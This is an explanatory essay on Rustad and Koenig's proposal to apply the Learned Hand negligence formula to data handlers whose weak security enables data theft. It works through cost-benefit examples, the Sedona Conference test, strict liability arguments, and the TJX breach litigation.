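# Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig on the Learned Hand negligence formula and information security

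## The Hand formula and the case for applying it to data theft

The Hand formula is a test American lawyers use to decide whether someone has been legally careless. Under it, a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution it failed to take (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the loss (L). Judge Learned Hand, of the federal appeals court in New York, stated the formula in 1947 in a case about a sunken barge. Sixty years later, Michael Rustad, a law professor at Suffolk University in Boston, and Thomas Koenig, a sociologist at Northeastern University, proposed that courts apply it to companies that let criminals obtain other people's personal information.

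Rustad and Koenig proposed applying the Hand formula to data theft in *Extending Learned Hand's Negligence Formula to Information Security Breaches* (2007). In "The Tort of Negligent Enablement of Cybercrime" (2005), they had argued for a new legal claim against developers whose defective software enables cybercrime. The later article is mainly about data handlers, the companies that hold or process personal information. Under its theory of "negligent enablement", a party whose poor security lets a criminal cause harm should be held responsible for that harm.

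### What a negligence claim requires

Negligence is a tort, a civil wrong for which the injured party can sue. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) points out that American tort law has grown mostly out of state standards and judges' rulings. A court could therefore, in principle, adopt Rustad and Koenig's proposal without new legislation.

*Suing the Insecure* (Henderson and Yarbrough, 2002) lists the four traditional elements of a negligence claim: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant's conduct fell short of the required standard of care, that failure caused harm, and the claimant suffered actual damage. Duty and standard of care are easy to confuse. Duty determines whether a company must take any care to protect a given person, and the standard determines how much care it must take.

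The Hand formula ordinarily sets the standard of care, and the law professor Sachin Pandya (2025) teaches it that way in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*. Rustad and Koenig also want to use its weighing of risk against burden to persuade courts that a duty exists. There is some precedent for this in *McClung v. Delta Square*, where the Tennessee Supreme Court balanced the foreseeability and gravity of harm against the burden of preventing it when it considered whether businesses must protect customers from criminals. But a court that finds no duty does not go on to compare B with P × L.

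### The sinking of the Anna C

The formula comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). On January 4, 1944, the Anna C, a barge loaded with flour, lay off a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied up outside it. A tug came to fetch a barge from the next pier. A line between the two rows of barges was in the way, so the tug's captain sent a deckhand and a harbormaster to check the moorings and then throw the line off. They adjusted the Anna C's ropes until they were satisfied. The tug had backed off about 75 feet when the ropes gave way and all six barges drifted downriver. The Anna C hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the bottom of the barge. It spilled its flour into the river and sank. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, its attendant, had gone ashore at five the previous afternoon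 and was still away 21 hours later.

The trial judge let the barge's owner, the Conners Marine Company, recover all of its damage from the tug's owner and the company that had chartered it. Hand and two colleagues cut that down. A bargee could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, they reasoned, since the deckhand and the harbormaster would have ignored any protest, so Conners recovered in full for the collision. But a bargee on board would have found the leak and called for the pumps. Conners therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. (Rustad and Koenig write that a runaway barge struck the Anna C, and that the trial court found her owner at fault. Both details are wrong, though nothing in their argument depends on them.)

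To get there, Hand had to decide whether leaving a barge unattended was careless. Earlier rulings pointed both ways. He explained that no general rule was possible, because the owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away, the gravity of the injury if she does, and the burden of adequate precautions. "Possibly", he added, algebra would make the idea clearer. The owner is liable if

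B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into it. He considered which way each quantity leaned. The harbor was crowded, wartime traffic kept tugs shifting barges in and out all day, and someone in a hurry was likely to do the job badly. On the other side, the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The actual holding was small: Conners should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless he had some excuse for being away. (He had offered one, and the court concluded that he had made it up.)

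### Reading the inequality

The formula B < P × L is a little loose, because few precautions remove a risk altogether. It is better to compare a precaution's cost with how much it lowers the expected loss. Pandya imagines a railroad whose trains have a 50% chance each year of starting a crop fire that does $200,000 of damage, for an expected loss of $100,000. Electrifying the line would end the fires but cost $200,000 a year, so the railroad need not do it. Spark arresters cost $35,000 a year and lower the chance of a fire to 30%, which reduces the expected loss to $60,000. Because the arresters cost less than the $40,000 they save, a railroad without them is negligent. If they cost $50,000 a year, a railroad without them would not be negligent, even though $50,000 is still well below P × L.

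Precautions that fail the test individually can also pass it in combination. In a variant of the example, arresters at $50,000 and a water tank at $15,000 each cost more than they save, but together they cost $65,000 and save $89,500. This matters for computer security because one safeguard often catches what another lets through. Rustad and Koenig define the burden as that of "a comprehensive security solution" rather than of any single measure.

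Under strict liability, unlike negligence, a party pays for the harm it causes whether or not it took reasonable care. In the railroad example, fires still destroy $60,000 of crops in an average year even with the $35,000 arresters in place. The farmers bear that loss under negligence, and the railroad bears it under strict liability. Both rules give the railroad reason to fit the arresters, since $35,000 plus $60,000 is less than $100,000. *Too Dangerous to Exist* (2020) proposes holding compromised internet platforms strictly liable as an abnormally dangerous activity. Rustad and Koenig do not go that far. Under negligence, a data handler that took every cost-justified precaution would owe the victims nothing if a thief still stole its files.

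### The argument of 2007

Henderson and Yarbrough had applied the Hand formula to computers in 2002, five years before Rustad and Koenig. They considered attacks in which a hacker takes over other people's insecure machines and uses them to flood a website with traffic. In February 2000, a fifteen-year-old living near Montreal had crippled the sites of CNN, Yahoo!, Amazon and eBay in this way. He had too little money to be worth suing, but the owners of the machines he hijacked, many of them universities, might have had enough. Rustad and Koenig applied the same reasoning to people whose personal details a company has failed to protect.

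Rustad and Koenig begin by arguing that data theft is foreseeable. Foreseeability matters because the thief is a third party, and courts have long been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime. Shopkeepers and landlords used to escape liability for attacks on their premises for this reason, until judges began to consider whether the crime was predictable. Rustad and Koenig argue that by 2007 no data handler could claim to be surprised by theft. In May of that year alone, 37 organizations reported losing files of personal information. In a survey of 197 senior executives, 61% named the compromise of corporate information systems as a major worry, against 55% for terrorism. Some courts, however, hold a landowner responsible only if it knew of a particular threat. Most data handlers would escape liability under that rule, since they seldom have warning of a particular attack.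 The argument therefore depends on the broader rule, under which it is enough that this kind of crime was foreseeable.

The next premise is that data handlers can prevent theft more cheaply than their customers can. A customer cannot encrypt a retailer's laptops, audit its contractors, control where the data goes, or negotiate better terms. For this reason Rustad and Koenig want courts to strike down contract clauses that excuse a data handler from liability for its own carelessness. They contrast this with skydiving, where a waiver is fair because the jumper chose a risk he could have declined. A bank's customer needs the service and must accept whatever security the bank provides.

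By 2007, many state and federal laws required companies to tell people about data breaches, and officials could seek penalties from companies that didn't, but none of these laws gave victims a right to sue over the poor security itself. Separate laws for finance and health care required security programs, and a victim could try to argue that violating one of them was automatically negligence (negligence per se). No plaintiff had yet won a computer security case that way, and Rustad and Koenig concede that Congress may never have meant to let private plaintiffs sue on that basis.

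From this they infer that firms underinvest in security. To put the inference in the formula's terms, suppose a precaution costs $50,000 a year and would cut a firm's own expected losses by $30,000 and its customers' by $40,000. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $70,000 in losses. But a firm that bears only its own losses saves $20,000 by skipping it. Liability would make the firm bear the customers' $40,000 as well.

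As evidence of neglect, Rustad and Koenig cite a 2007 survey in which executives described encryption as the accepted standard for protecting data, but only 18% of respondents required it on laptops "most of the time". The survey's sponsor sold encryption software, and the figure is not evidence that the threat of lawsuits would have changed anyone's habits. Firms already lose money and customers when data goes missing, but the argument requires only that they bear less than the whole loss, which is hard to dispute.

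Rustad and Koenig conclude that courts should recognize a duty to secure personal data and treat a data handler as negligent whenever it fails to take a cost-justified precaution. Victims could then claim damages. Passing data to a contractor would not transfer liability, so a company would have to check the contractor's security too.

### Putting the cost on the cheapest avoider

Victims can rarely find the thief, and he rarely has the money to compensate them, so somebody else usually has to bear the loss. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that lawyers look for the "least cost avoider", the party able to prevent the harm most cheaply. The aim is to minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. A company might be able to stop a theft for $10 a customer, while each customer would have to spend $100 to do the same. If the customers bear the loss, they will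 spend ten times more than necessary or, more likely, nobody will act and the theft will happen.

Where the parties can bargain, the law's choice of whom to hold liable matters less, because a contract can assign the job of preventing harm to whoever can do it at lower cost. The Cato Institute's *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* illustrates this with a driver and a retailer. If the two can easily negotiate and the driver has adequate means, they can divide responsibility between themselves. If the driver is poor, a retailer that faces no liability will leave him to face the claims, because claimants can collect no more than he has. Data theft meets neither condition, because customers cannot bargain over security and the thief cannot or will not pay.

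Rustad and Koenig had already used the idea in *Rebooting Cybertort Law* (2005), against internet service providers, a term they stretched to cover websites and portals. One of them had answered a Yahoo! advertisement for a used Porsche at less than half its book value. Shortly before they were due to meet, the seller wrote that he was abroad with a sick wife and needed a 10% deposit. Yahoo!, they argued, had the records to trace such a person and was in a position to collect complaints about him from other buyers. It could also take him offline. (A wary buyer could simply keep his money, which is cheaper still, so the example is weaker than it looks.)

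Even so, they proposed making providers liable only after actual notice of wrongdoing, because a duty to inspect everything on their services would be too burdensome and would chill free expression. The 2007 proposal has no such limit, so a data handler would have to act before anything went wrong. Hand's variables partly justify the difference, because a company that secures its own databases does not have to police what millions of strangers post. Its burden is therefore smaller and does not restrict speech.

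In *Carroll Towing*, the barge owner could have avoided part of the harm by keeping a bargee aboard, and bore a third of the sinking loss for failing to. A person whose details are on a company's stolen laptop could not have prevented the theft, though watching for fraud afterwards may limit the damage. That makes the data handler a strong candidate for least-cost avoider. This argument alone does not settle how much the data handler must do, and it would support strict liability just as well. The Hand formula limits the duty to precautions that cost less than the expected loss they would prevent.

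### Statutes and industry custom

Rustad and Koenig meant the formula to "supplement but not supplant" the standards that some industries already had to meet. A bank would still have to run the security program that federal law requires. The formula would apply where no such rule existed, or where an industry's usual practice was too lax.

Rustad and Koenig also rely on Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which concerned vessels without radio receivers. The owners argued that their industry had not generally adopted receivers. Hand answered that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. On this view, a data handler cannot defend itself merely by showing that its competitors do not encrypt either. Hand gave custom more weight in *Carroll Towing*, where he allowed that it should perhaps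 control if bargees in New York Harbor customarily went ashore at night.

Rustad and Koenig had reason to prefer the stricter line because data security in 2007 had few settled customs to defer to and no agreed standard even for encryption. That reason weakens as an industry's standards mature. Until they do, a court has no established practice to rely on and must weigh B against P × L itself. As Pandya notes, Hand cautioned in 1949 that the variables are hard to estimate precisely. Judges do not usually instruct juries in the formula.

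## Estimating probability, loss and burden in a data breach

Rustad and Koenig tried to estimate the variables for a data breach, starting with the probability of harm (P). They split P into the chance that a company loses data through poor security and the chance that a criminal then misuses it. A burglar who takes an employee's laptop from a house usually wants the laptop itself, so misuse of the files is unlikely. A gang that hacks into a company's website to get credit card numbers will probably use them.

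A customer's chance of suffering misuse is the probability that the data is lost multiplied by the probability that lost data is misused, and a precaution can reduce either. A locked cabinet makes a laptop harder to steal, while encryption makes the files on a stolen laptop unreadable to the thief. Lost laptops and other storage devices accounted for a third of data thefts in a 2006 survey that Rustad and Koenig cite, more than any other cause. Their main example therefore involves common loss and fairly rare misuse.

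### The size of the loss

To estimate the loss (L), Rustad and Koenig relied on business surveys. Forrester Research had recently estimated that a data breach cost between $90 and $305 per lost record. A 2006 Ponemon Institute survey of American companies put the average direct cost at $4.7 million, with a range from $226,000 to $22 million. The $4.7 million is probably the total cost, and the direct cost was probably nearer $1.4 million. Rustad and Koenig's footnotes give $54 per record in direct costs, $30 in lost productivity and $98 in lost business, and the last two come to about $3.4 million per company.

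Ponemon still studies the cost of data breaches, now for IBM. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives an average cost of $4.99 million worldwide and $11.5 million in the United States, based on 602 data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The American figure is more comparable to the 2006 survey, though inflation explains part of the increase. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* cites an IBM figure of $166 per record for customers' personal information, in a discussion of data breaches involving AI tools that employees use without approval.

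These surveys measure what a data breach costs the company. According to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), nearly two-thirds of the average cost in 2026 came from detecting and escalating the incident and from lost business. The money a customer loses to fraud, or the days she spends clearing her name with a bank, would be in addition to the company's cost.

### The burden and the laptop case

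Precautions vary widely in cost. Rustad and Koenig think encryption is easy to justify. For laptops, they cite research firm Gartner's estimate that a company could encrypt its data for as little as $6 per customer account, while compromised data would cost it at least $90 per account. But they call staff training, outside consultants, data monitoring and audits of every company in the chain "enormously expensive".

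The formula compares B with P × L, so encryption does not necessarily pay just because its $6 cost is less than L, which is $90. Since 6 ÷ 90 is about 0.067, encryption is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of a $90 loss by more than 6.7 percentage points over the period that the $6 covers. If the loss were $305, the top of Forrester's range, a reduction of 2 points would be enough.

Under the Hand formula, whether a company is negligent can depend on which event causes the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laptop has a 10% chance of going missing, a missing laptop has a 10% chance of leading to misuse, and encryption costs $6 per account and would prevent the whole loss. If every missing laptop costs $90 per account, the expected cost is 10% of $90, or $9, and a company that does not encrypt is negligent. If only misuse costs $90, the expected cost is 1% of $90, or $0.90,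 and the company is not negligent.

Both patterns of loss can occur, but to different people. A company that loses unencrypted files has to investigate and notify its customers whether or not anyone reads the files, and some customers will leave. Customers mostly lose money only if somebody misuses their details. If a court counts the company's costs, the $9 is enough by itself to justify encryption, although a company that understood its own interests would encrypt without being sued. If the court counts only the customers' losses, misuse would have to cost the average customer more than $600 before the company had to encrypt.

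Rustad and Koenig do not say clearly whose losses belong in L. They want to compensate victims, but they propose taking L from a commercial calculator that estimates a company's spending on investigation, notification and regulatory compliance. They also list attorneys' fees and possible fines among the costs. Including these is partly circular, because a company's legal bill depends on whether the law holds it liable. If the aim is to minimize the total cost of data theft, a court should add the company's losses to its customers' losses and leave out transfers between them.

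### The Sedona Conference's version

The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021) is more explicit about whose losses count. Sedona is a nonprofit legal research institute, and it wrote the test for disputes in which a company already has a duty to provide reasonable security. Under the test, a company's security is unreasonable if a different or additional precaution would burden the company and others by less than it would benefit the claimant and others. As a formula:

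B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂

H is the magnitude of the harm. The subscript 1 marks the security the company had, and 2 marks the alternative. The left side is the added burden and the right side is the reduction in expected harm, so this is the same comparison as in Pandya's example of the railroad and its spark arresters. A court makes this comparison using what the company knew or could reasonably have known at the time of the data breach.

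Sedona defines the burden broadly to include any loss of service to the public and any new risks the precaution creates, minus any savings from a lower risk to the company. Its definition of harm is narrower and covers only harm for which local law allows a claim. A court that does not recognize anxiety or loss of privacy as an injury would leave them out of H.

In one of Sedona's invented cases, a startup holds mortgage records on about 20 million borrowers. It learns of a flaw in its software and schedules the repair for several months later. The claimants' expert estimates that an immediate repair would have cut the chance of harmful misuse in the meantime from 12.2% to 1.7%. With $740,000 of harm at stake, this would have reduced the expected loss by $77,700. The repair costs $5,000, but the startup shows that rushing it carried a 59% chance of shutting down the service for two days,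 which would have cost its clients $35,000 a day. That risk adds an expected $41,300 to the burden, for a total of $46,300. This is less than $77,700, so the delay was unreasonable.

In another case, a medical laboratory left one computer poorly secured because its largest client's billing software would not run otherwise. Securing it would have cost $1,000 plus $1.8 million a year in lost profit. The laboratory had estimated that a data breach would cost it $5 million, and had ignored a further $10 million of harm to patients. State officials argue that securing the computer would have lowered the annual chance of a breach by 28.2 percentage points. By that estimate, the laboratory would have cut its own expected losses by only $1.41 million a year, so it had no financial reason to act. But patients' expected losses would have fallen by another $2.82 million a year, so under the Hand formula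 the laboratory should have secured the computer.

Sedona also describes a case similar to the stolen laptop, in which a doctor leaves behind a tablet that holds 20,000 patients' records and is protected only by a four-digit code. The hospital had rejected a stronger login because the tablets went to remote clinics with unreliable internet connections, where a doctor locked out of the records might give a patient the wrong treatment. On the hospital's own 25-point scale, the stronger login would have reduced the risk to privacy from 8 to 4 but raised the risk to health from 5 to 12. If the adjudicator accepts those scores, the added burden of 7 exceeds the benefit of 4, and the weaker login was reasonable. Encrypting an office laptop rarely involves such a trade-off, which is partly why it is a favorable example for Rustad and Koenig.

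### Outsourcing and industry custom

When a company sends its data to a contractor, the precaution to weigh is usually inspecting and monitoring the contractor. Rustad and Koenig wrote when American companies were moving call centers and back offices to India. They argued that low pay and high turnover made insider theft more likely, and cited thieves in Pune who had taken $426,000. Because an overseas contractor is usually beyond the practical reach of American courts, the victim would sue the American company for negligent entrustment, for passing on the data without checking the contractor's security.

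Rustad and Koenig's evidence that outsourcing raises P is thin. It is mostly news stories, and they also cite a study that found India had the best information security of the top forty outsourcing destinations. Their distinction between kinds of work is more useful. A contractor that writes source code may never see a customer's details, while a call center handles them all day and needs much closer supervision.

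The cost of an audit per account also depends on the size of the company, unlike the $6 for encryption. Suppose an audit costs $150,000 a year and each compromised account costs $90. A company with 100,000 accounts pays $1.50 per account, and the audit is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of compromise by 1.7 percentage points. A company with 5,000 accounts pays $30 per account, and the audit would have to lower the chance by 33 points. Rustad and Koenig write that American companies must either monitor these contractors closely or close the operations. Their formula does not support such a general rule, though the smaller company might still have to choose a safer contractor if the extra cost were low enough.

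A company might reply that its competitors do not inspect their contractors either. Rustad and Koenig answer with *The T.J. Hooper*, the 1932 case about vessels without radio receivers. They describe Hand as condemning an industry custom of going without radios, but the Sedona Conference quotes him as finding "no custom at all as to receiving sets", since some owners had them and others did not. He also stated a broader principle, that a whole industry can lag behind. What most companies do is usually prudent, so it is good evidence of reasonable care. It is weaker evidence when the companies save money by skipping a precaution and their customers bear the risk.

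Sedona gives custom different weight depending on who relies on it. If a claimant proves that a company ignored a well-known security custom, the company has to justify doing so, perhaps by showing that it used an equally effective alternative or that the customary precaution cost at least as much as it was worth. A company that followed the custom can offer that as evidence of reasonable care, but may still lose.

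### Whether courts have the data

Rustad and Koenig concede that the formula is "of greater analytical than operational significance", because precise data for its variables rarely exists. They took the point from Judge Richard Posner's opinion in *McCarty v. Pheasant Run* (1987), where he observed that the parties do not give juries the information needed to quantify the variables. Posner thought it was easier to measure the cost of a precaution than to put a price on personal injuries.

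P is at least as difficult to estimate for data theft. Rustad and Koenig suggest that courts take judicial notice of recent data breaches, which means accepting them as facts without formal proof. But a list of companies that lost data does not show how likely a company is to lose it, because the list leaves out the companies that did not. IBM's sample also leaves out organizations that had no breach. Baker Donelson reports that 53% of the organizations in the sample had not encrypted their sensitive data. To learn whether encryption would have helped, one would also need to know how many organizations without a breach had encrypted theirs.

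Estimates of L vary widely too. The Sedona Conference notes that published figures run from $0.58 to $200 or more per record. At $0.58, spending $6 per record on encryption would not pay for itself even if the company were certain to lose the data. At $200, it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of loss by 3 percentage points.

Sedona anticipates the cynical objection that a judge or jury will choose whatever probability produces the result they want. It answers that security professionals routinely estimate such probabilities and have published methods for doing so. Its example of the medical laboratory shows the limits of that answer. Both sides use the same method, but the laboratory estimates that securing the computer would have lowered the annual risk by only 2.7 percentage points, while the state officials estimate 28.2. On the laboratory's estimate, the benefit to patients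 is $270,000 instead of $2.82 million, and the laboratory wins. With a published method, each expert must at least explain the estimate, but someone still has to decide which expert to believe.

The formula can be useful without exact figures. In the laptop case, a court only needs to decide whether encryption would have lowered the risk by more than about 7 percentage points, and the answer may be obvious for a laptop that travels every day and holds thousands of accounts. Hand thought the formula could help identify which factor would decide a case. It is least useful when the burden and the benefit are close, because a small change in an estimate can then reverse the verdict.

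Some evidence suggests that people use this reasoning in practice. Chris Cronin, who helped write Sedona's test, reports on the website of the security consultancy HALOCK that the test's principles have helped companies, claimants and regulators settle more quickly and for smaller fines. This is weak evidence because HALOCK sells advice on applying the test. In court, claimants have sometimes failed because they lacked more ordinary proof. In *Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016), a federal appeals court rejected a negligence claim over a data breach because the claimant had not shown what security was normal in the defendant's industry.

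### Strict liability as an alternative

If courts cannot reliably tell whether a company took reasonable care, they could instead apply strict liability, which holds a company liable whether or not it was careless. The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued for strict liability for leaks from databases of personal information in a paper that Shostack + Friends Blog recommended in *Reservoirs of Data* (2006). Tracy Miller, in *Navigating Data Security Challenges*, suggests that legislatures consider letting courts hold companies liable for data breaches, because negligence is difficult to determine. Justin Hurwitz makes a more detailed case for strict liability in *Cyberensuring Security*, a 2016 discussion draft.

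Hurwitz starts from the fact that nobody can prove a complex program is free of flaws, so even careful companies will sometimes lose data. Several businesses are usually involved, each can blame the others, and customers cannot inspect any of their systems. In practice, Hurwitz argues, negligence law has left the victims to bear nearly all the losses. Under strict liability, a victim would not have to identify a precaution that the company should have taken. The company, which has much better information than the court, would estimate the costs and benefits of precautions instead.

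Hurwitz concedes that, as with the railroad and its spark arresters, strict liability does not in theory make companies more careful than negligence does. But under strict liability a company would also pay for the losses that remain after it has taken every worthwhile precaution. It would recover the cost through its prices, so its customers would in effect be buying insurance.

Hurwitz considers this the main advantage. Companies would buy insurance against the claims, and insurers would inspect their security and collect data on attacks. Over time, that data might supply the estimates of P that courts now lack. To encourage companies to buy insurance, Hurwitz would have uninsured companies pay a multiple of damages fixed by statute, while insured companies paid only for losses that victims could prove. *Economic Justice via Public Insurance*, a California Law Review note, favors a public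 insurance program and draws on the history of workers' compensation.

Insurance can raise prices enough to drive away low-risk customers, and it can make people careless. Hurwitz thinks neither problem is serious here, because the risk is spread fairly evenly and customers can do little about it. This argument is convincing for a theft from a company's own database, but less so when a thief gets in with a password that the customer also used on other sites.

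Defenders of negligence have good replies. A careful company may lose data to a foreign intelligence service it had no realistic way of stopping, and it is not obvious that the company should pay. The Sedona Conference notes the objection that strict liability would make companies guarantors against loss, however reasonable their security was. Other companies can also learn from a negligence ruling which precaution was missing, whereas a strict liability ruling need only establish that the data breach happened and caused harm.

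Strict liability also leaves the court to value the harm. Hurwitz accepts this, and wants the Federal Trade Commission to draw up a schedule of damages. But a legislature can set damages without adopting strict liability. California allows $100 to $750 per consumer per incident, according to the legal news site JD Supra, and still makes liability depend on whether the company's security was reasonable. So some of the benefits Hurwitz hopes for would come from the schedule, whichever liability rule applied.

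The strongest reason to prefer strict liability is that courts make mistakes. A claimant can win in negligence only by pointing to a precaution that the company should have taken, and the company holds most of the evidence about its systems. If claimants often miss such precautions, companies can skip them without being held liable. Strict liability would then make companies more careful in practice.

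## Why poor security alone does not win compensation

Even if a court has good figures for all three variables, and they show that a company should have encrypted its laptops, a customer whose details were on a stolen laptop could still lose. She must also prove that the company owed her a duty of care and that she suffered a kind of harm that negligence law compensates.

Rustad and Koenig use the formula to decide both whether a company had a duty to take care and whether it took enough. But a judge usually decides duty early, for a whole class of cases, before either side has produced much evidence about security, while a jury usually decides whether a particular company should have taken a particular precaution. A plaintiff could easily establish a duty under the formula, because there is nearly always some precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent.

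### Crimes on business premises

Rustad and Koenig base their legal argument for a duty on premises liability, the law on injuries people suffer on someone else's property. Their main case began in September 1990, when a fugitive abducted Dorothy McClung at gunpoint from a Wal-Mart parking lot in Memphis. He raped her and shut her in the trunk of her car, where she suffocated. Her husband sued Wal-Mart and the shopping center's owner for providing no security in the lot. Police records showed about 164 criminal incidents on or near the lot since May 1989.

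Under a Tennessee rule from 1975, most businesses had no duty to protect customers from a crime unless they knew, or had reason to know, that it was happening or about to happen. Justice White, writing for the state's supreme court, abandoned that rule in *McClung v. Delta Square Limited Partnership* (1996). (Rustad and Koenig date the case to 2006.) Some other states required evidence of earlier crimes on or near the premises, and critics objected that the first victim always lost. Others considered all the circumstances, including the neighborhood and the lighting, which came close to making businesses insurers of their customers' safety. White chose a balancing test instead. Under that test, a business may have to bear a substantial burden if serious harm is highly foreseeable. Otherwise, cheap measures such as better lighting or trimmed shrubbery may be enough.

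Rustad and Koenig expected defendants in data theft cases to argue for the narrower "specific harm" rule, under which a company is liable only if it knew of the particular threat. They also describe a second version, which requires the same crime to have happened on the premises before. Under that version, a data handler would be liable only from its second theft onward.

*McClung* helps Rustad and Koenig less than it seems to, however. White added that a duty will "almost always require" earlier crimes on the premises or in the immediate vicinity, and a database has no vicinity in the physical sense. Rustad and Koenig might answer that all connected computers are in the same high-crime area, because hackers scan the whole internet around the clock. But in 1962 New Jersey's highest court gave the foreseeability of crime everywhere as a reason for refusing to impose a duty. Earlier attacks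 on the same company, or on similar companies through the same weakness, would be better evidence for a duty.

### Duties drawn from statutes

If a court would not infer a duty by weighing risk against burden, Rustad and Koenig hoped a statute might supply one. Their main example is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which requires financial institutions to keep a written security program. The safeguards must suit the company's size and complexity, the nature of its activities and the sensitivity of its customers' information. Rustad and Koenig call this the functional equivalent of a standard of care. It overlaps with the Hand formula because a company's size affects how heavy a burden is, and sensitive information makes losses larger.

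Even a duty taken from the Act may not help a victim. In *Guin v. Brazos Higher Education Service* (2006), a thief stole a student lender's laptop from an employee's home. The laptop held unencrypted customer data. The lender accepted that the Act gave it a duty of care, but the federal judge in Minnesota held that it had met that duty because it had safeguards and written policies, and the Act did not require encryption. Rustad and Koenig discuss only the judge's other reason for dismissing the claim, that the customer had suffered no injury.

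### The TJX data breach

In 2007 Rustad and Koenig had a large test case in front of them. TJX, the Massachusetts company that owns the T.J. Maxx discount stores, discovered in December 2006 that intruders had been getting into its computers since July 2005. It announced the intrusion the following month. Rustad and Koenig give the number of stolen card numbers as 45.6 million. The District of Massachusetts' *In re TJX Companies Retail Security Breach Litigation* (2007) has at least 45.7 million, and the trade report *Visa and TJX Settle for $40.9M* has 94 million. (Rustad and Koenig link the 45.6 million cards to 451,000 consumers, which would be about a hundred cards each. The 451,000 were customers whose identification details TJX had recorded when they returned goods without a receipt.)

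Rustad and Koenig predicted that the plaintiffs would have "little difficulty" proving that TJX owed them reasonable care. They reasoned that a shop has to protect its customers from foreseeable attackers, so it should also have to protect them from foreseeable hackers. They expected the main dispute to be whether TJX could have prevented the theft at reasonable cost, for instance through regular security audits.

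The shoppers' case never tested the prediction, because TJX settled it. According to Bexis (2008), the parties proposed the deal in September 2007, eight months after the announcement, and the court approved it the following July. *TJX Companies Retail Security Breach Litigation*, by the law firm Berger Montague, gives the main terms. Shoppers whose card numbers were at risk could choose $15 to $30 in cash or $30 to $60 in store vouchers. Those whose driver's license numbers were at risk got three years of credit monitoring and identity theft insurance, which would have cost $390 at retail. Some customers could also claim for identity theft losses above $60, but TJX would scale those payments down if they totaled more than $1 million.

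The banks that had issued the cards had reimbursed customers for fraud, monitored accounts and replaced cards. AmeriFirst, a bank in Alabama, sued on behalf of all of them in May 2007. The trial judge dismissed its negligence claim on October 12. Rustad and Koenig do not mention the decision in their article, though they last checked their web sources about a month after it.

Judge Boudin (2009) upheld the dismissal in *In re TJX Companies Retail Security Breach Litigation*, writing for the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts. He did not decide whether TJX owed the banks a duty or whether its security was poor. Massachusetts law barred the banks from recovering purely financial losses in negligence without personal injury or property damage. AmeriFirst argued that the theft had destroyed its property by making the card information worthless. Boudin accepted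 that electronic data can have value and lose it, but concluded that this loss had not come from physical destruction.

The banks' other claims did not help them. Visa and MasterCard required firewalls and encryption, but the banks could not enforce those rules because the contracts barred third parties from doing so. The trial judge had also dismissed a claim of negligence per se, and the banks gave up a separate argument based on the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Rustad and Koenig's fallback therefore failed in the case they use as their main example. Insure Reinsure reports that the highest court in Massachusetts also applied the economic loss rule in another case, which credit unions brought over stolen card data.

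Boudin did revive a claim that TJX's poor security was an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection law. His original opinion quoted a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint alleging that TJX's failures caused substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not offset by benefits to consumers or competition. That is close to Hand's weighing of harm against burden, though without numbers. The First Circuit later replaced the passage in an erratum to *In re TJX*, explaining that a practice can be unfair even if the FTC has not specifically condemned it. The court only let the claim go forward, so it never compared TJX's security costs with the losses.

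In November 2007, TJX reached an agreement with Visa that let many banks accept payment instead of suing. The agreement was worth up to $40.9 million and depended on Visa's bargaining power rather than on negligence law.

### The present-injury requirement

Customers face a different obstacle, proving damage, when nobody has yet misused their data. After the theft in *Guin*, the lender wrote to all of its roughly 550,000 customers. One of them sued, but had no evidence that anyone had opened his files, let alone stolen his identity. The judge held that future harm "not yet realized" does not count as damage.

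In *Forbes v. Wells Fargo* (2006), a court in the same federal district reached the same result. Thieves had taken computers from a contractor that printed statements for the bank's mortgage and student loan customers. The files held unencrypted names, Social Security numbers and account numbers. Two customers sued the bank for the contractor's poor security and lost because they could not show that anyone had misused their data. The court explained that a claimant can recover for an increased risk of future harm only if the risk results from a present injury and the future harm is reasonably certain.

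These rulings do not fit the Hand formula well. The formula counts every possible loss in advance, weighted by its probability, while a court compensates only people who have actually suffered one. In theory, the totals can still match if the company fully compensates every customer who suffers fraud. In practice, a victim must also trace the fraud to this company, and her details may have leaked from several. Suppose a theft of 100,000 accounts would lead to fraud of $500 on 1,000 of them, a total of $500,000. A $300,000 precaution that prevented the theft would be worthwhile. But if only one victim in five can prove where the thief got her details, the company expects to pay $100,000 and will save money by not taking the precaution.

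Rustad and Koenig compare data theft to toxic exposure. A person who has inhaled asbestos may be healthy but needs regular tests. Some states make the polluter pay for these tests, called medical monitoring, while others require a present injury first. Rustad and Koenig want courts to treat data theft as an injury in itself, or at least award the cost of watching credit reports and taking other protective steps.

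The analogy with toxic exposure works well for costs, because credit monitoring has a price, a sensible person may well buy it after a theft, and it is easier to value than the risk itself. The analogy is weaker where the customer can cancel a card, or where a burglar probably wiped the laptop and sold it. *Stollenwerk v. Tri-West* (2005) concerned hard drives stolen from a health care company. The Arizona federal judge was not convinced that exposure of data was "entirely dissimilar" from exposure to toxic substances, but would not award damages for a raised risk of identity fraud over the next seven years.

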